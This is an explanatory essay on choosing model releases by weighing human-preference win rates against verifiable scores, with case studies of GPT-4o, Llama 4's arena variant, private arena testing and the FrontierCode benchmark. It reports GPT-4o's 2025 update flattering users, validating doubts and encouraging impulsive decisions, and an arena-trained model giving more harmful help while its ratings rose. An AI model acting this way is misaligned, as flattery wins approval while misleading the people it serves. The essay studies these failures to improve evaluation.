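If the win rate and the verifiable scores both rise, the developer should still check that the mathematics gain appears on questions newer than the tuning data, and that both checkpoints were tested with the same reasoning mode and token budget. They should also compare response lengths, because a checkpoint that writes twice as much may be more accurate and better liked, but its users will wait longer and pay for twice as many tokens.

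When win rate and accuracy on verifiable tasks both fall, the cause is often a fault in the model or its setup. In RSI Arena, according to Huang and colleagues, the base model had never learned to end its answers, so all ten agents had to teach their models to stop. A checkpoint that loses this habit, or runs with the wrong chat template, will produce answers that voters dislike and scoring programs misread. If the answers look normal, training may have gone on too long, and an earlier checkpoint may do better on both measures.

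When the two measures disagree after preference tuning, the most likely pattern is a higher win rate with a lower verifiable score. The developer can re-mark the saved answers to rule out a formatting failure, then sort the wins by correctness to see where they come from. A checkpoint that explains correct answers better may suit a chat product even if it no longer suits marking homework. The developer could release it for chat and keep the older model available to customers who need the accuracy.

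Accuracy can also rise while the win rate falls, as happened with Olmo 3's 32B Instruct model during reinforcement learning. In that case, the comparisons worth reading are those the newer checkpoint lost despite answering correctly. A system prompt or a short round of preference tuning can often fix bare or untidy answers. If the output goes straight into other software, nobody will read the prose, so a lower win rate may not matter.

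### An update that passed its tests

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

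Before the release, OpenAI had collected both kinds of evidence: offline tests of mathematics, coding and chat, and an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI's A/B tests record ratings, side-by-side preferences and how people use the model. The offline tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they had no score to support this because none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

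The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025), the company's own specification for its models already had a section on avoiding it.

Both kinds of evidence apparently looked fine, but OpenAI published no figures, so this isn't a documented case of a win rate rising while a verifiable score fell. It is more troubling for the procedure above than such a case would be, because limits on mathematics and coding wouldn't have stopped the update, and a win rate would have favoured it. The developer also needs limits on behaviour that neither measure covers. For sycophancy, the developer could limit how many right answers the model changes to wrong ones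 when the user suggests a wrong answer.

RSI Arena had a similar gap. The agents' instructions didn't mention safety, and after the second round the MiniMax-trained model's score for harmful help on the StrongREJECT test rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Its human rating went up over the same period.

OpenAI then committed to treating problems such as hallucination, deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, gave hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

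A tester's bad feeling is weak evidence, and a company that stopped every launch for one would rarely release anything. But in April 2025, OpenAI could have delayed the release by a few days to ask the uneasy testers for examples, write a few hundred similar prompts, and compare the old and new versions on them.

### A different model for the arena

Three weeks earlier, Meta had released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised strong results in reasoning and coding and a rating of 1417 on LMArena, as Chatbot Arena was then called. But the rating was for an "experimental chat version", not the downloadable model.

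According to *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025), the experimental version ranked second on the arena, or fifth with style control. When the arena's operators added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd. Small differences in rating can move a model many places, but the operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, in which its answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoji. Style control doesn't adjust for emoji or a cheerful tone, so even fifth place may have been too high.

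LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to update the leaderboard's policies (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Meta had some defence. The model's name on the arena included "Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets and attributed uneven results to early problems with how other services ran the models.

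Scoring did affect some of the early results. Artificial Analysis started accepting multiple-choice answers worded as "The best answer is A", which raised its overall score for Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model, from 36 to 43. Maverick's score rose only from 49 to 50. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, admitted months later that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

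Meta evidently knew that the two goals could conflict. It wrote in its announcement that too much SFT and DPO could limit what a model learned in reinforcement learning and lower its accuracy in reasoning, coding and mathematics. It therefore kept both stages light and used DPO at the end to improve response quality.

The episode shows why the win rate and the verifiable scores in a release table have to come from the same checkpoint. A customer who saw the rating next to the reasoning scores would naturally have assumed that one model had achieved both. The episode doesn't show whether tuning for votes made the experimental version less accurate, because that would require testing both versions on the same benchmarks.

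### How much private testing can add

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the arena in the run-up to Llama 4, and another 16 on the arena's separate image leaderboard. Google had 10 private variants on the main arena between January and March. The developers could try several variants and publish only the best result, which is the same selection problem as in the ten-checkpoint example.

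Singh and colleagues and the arena's operators disagree about how much testing several variants raises a model's rating. In the paper's simulations, the benefit is about 100 rating points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 for 20 variants in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. By LMArena's analysis, 50 tests with 3,000 votes would add only about 11 points.

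LMArena's figure is about right if the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes each and no ties, the best of 50 equal models would be rated about 14 points too high, or about 12 if a third of the votes are ties. Inflation is larger with fewer votes. Singh and colleagues submitted the same image model to the arena twice under different names and got ratings of 1052 and 1069, each with an interval of about 21 points either way. At that level of noise, the best of 27 equal variants would be rated about 21 points too high, which is equivalent to a 53% win rate over an equally good model.

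LMArena replied that the two intervals overlap, so the ratings aren't evidence of any difference in performance. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can publish the 1069 rating and withhold the 1052 gains points from noise alone.

The operators have a stronger case when they say that the bias fades as new people vote, but it fades more slowly if the early votes stay in the rating. If a rating were inflated by 11 points after 3,000 votes, it would still be inflated by about 7 after another 2,000. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label the rating "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

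Private testing can also find a version that people really prefer. Singh and colleagues submitted two different variants of a larger image model, which got ratings of 1097 and 1059, a gap a little larger than chance would usually produce. LMArena says a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that seems right for human preference. But we can't tell from the votes whether the preferred variant also gets more answers right.

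Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same training budget but with different shares of arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and uses an LLM judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, not preference tuning. Still, it is another case of a large win-rate gain with limited improvement on other tests.

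Neither side is disinterested. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

### What votes and answer keys each do best

Many requests to chatbots have no answer key, such as those for a condolence letter, a holiday plan or a clear explanation, and few of the voters' questions in RSI Arena were about mathematics. A developer who chose models by exam scores alone would not measure the quality of much of what the product does. Even Singh and colleagues, who strongly criticize the arena, accept that academic multiple-choice tests fail to reflect how people now use these models.

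Votes also stay current, whereas fixed tests leak into training data and become less informative. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the arena's operators argued that if testing helps a model match "millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". People are the customers, and a model that gets every exam question right is no use to someone who can't follow its answers.

The case for verifiable scores is that votes are only as good as the voter's ability to check the answer, and that ability doesn't improve as the work gets harder. A visitor can judge a limerick in seconds but will rarely take the time to check a factual answer. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Anthropic's latest models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A casual voter could only say whether such a proof looked impressive, while a proof-checking program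 can confirm every step.

The two arguments mostly apply to different tasks. The reader's opinion is most of what matters for a condolence letter, so the win rate should count most there. A reader won't discover an error in a tax calculation until the bill arrives, so accuracy on tasks with verifiable answers should count more. The decision is harder for tasks like medical advice, which has to be correct but which patients also have to understand and be willing to follow.

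The procedure chooses by win rate but sets limits on verifiable scores, because win rates can mislead more easily within one lineage. Tuned checkpoints often gain votes through style alone, and even a judge who spotted every error would barely reduce those gains. It is harder to raise a score on new, accurately marked questions without answering more of them correctly. But a developer whose users mostly want stories and advice should set looser limits on mathematics scores, and may need to spend more on good human comparisons than on another test.

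### Would a maintainer merge it?

Software is one of the mixed cases. Tests can show that a program works, but the people who maintain it also care whether they can read and change it later. Cognition, a coding company, designed its FrontierCode benchmark to measure both. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which models with high scores on older coding benchmarks often wrote changes that maintainers wouldn't accept.

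The maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and the marking criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are "blockers", which check for faults that would stop a maintainer from accepting the change. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and the rest get a weighted score that also covers qualities such as style and readability. This resembles the procedure for choosing a release, which applies fixed limits first and then makes finer judgments of quality.

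Programs run the maintainers' tests and check that the change doesn't break existing features or touch unrelated files. If the model wrote its own tests, the benchmark runs them on the original, broken code, where they should fail. An LLM reviews the code's quality against written instructions.

One task asks the model to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the function for only the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines as ordinary error output. The program behaves correctly, but if someone later changes where warnings go, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution fails.

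A maintainer's view of what should block a change is also a preference, but it differs from an Arena vote. An expert on the project stated it before seeing the answers, so a confident summary of the changes can't sway it, and it applies equally to every model. Still, the LLM reviewer may have the same biases as other LLM judges, and equally competent programmers may disagree with the maintainers about what should block a change.

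Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) draws tasks from 55% more projects and has 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1.

Cognition also sells a coding model, SWE-2, and advertises its FrontierCode score. It made SWE-2 by giving another company's model, Kimi K3, further reinforcement learning, so the two models form a lineage. Cognition's figures, including those in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), allow a comparison of gains:

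| Test | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2% | 50.0% | 5.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 17.7% | 23.9% | 6.2 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 5.8 |

Terminal-Bench checks only whether a solution works, not whether a maintainer would like it, so working code and acceptable code improved together in this lineage. A leaderboard gives a different impression, because SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth among the eight models that Cognition compares on both versions of FrontierCode, even though its lead over its starting model grew slightly.

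These results come from one company, on a benchmark it controls and whose tasks it keeps private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the main set in version 1.1 as having only 100 tasks, so each task is worth a full point. The benchmark may be too small to enforce a limit of a point or two, but it is a good model for a developer's own tests. For example, a law firm could ask its partners to list the faults that would stop them from sending a letter, then mark every checkpoint's drafts against that list.

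### What developers publish

Release announcements usually contain both kinds of evidence, but rarely in a form that lets a reader weigh them. The introduction to Anthropic's November 2026 announcement lists achievements such as a formal proof, a set of difficult software migrations and three working electronic devices. It also reports that testers found the new models clearer than earlier versions, but gives no win rate. A reader can reasonably conclude that the models are very capable, but can't tell how much of the improvement people would notice in ordinary conversation.

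OpenAI's 2025 commitment to block launches over behaviour problems is the closest of these documents to a stated release rule. Under it, good A/B results can't override serious concerns about a model's behaviour. The commitment doesn't specify how large a loss in mathematics or factual accuracy would block a release, or how many versions the company may test before it reports the best one. Without those two numbers, outsiders can't tell whether a published gain came from a better model or from selective reporting.
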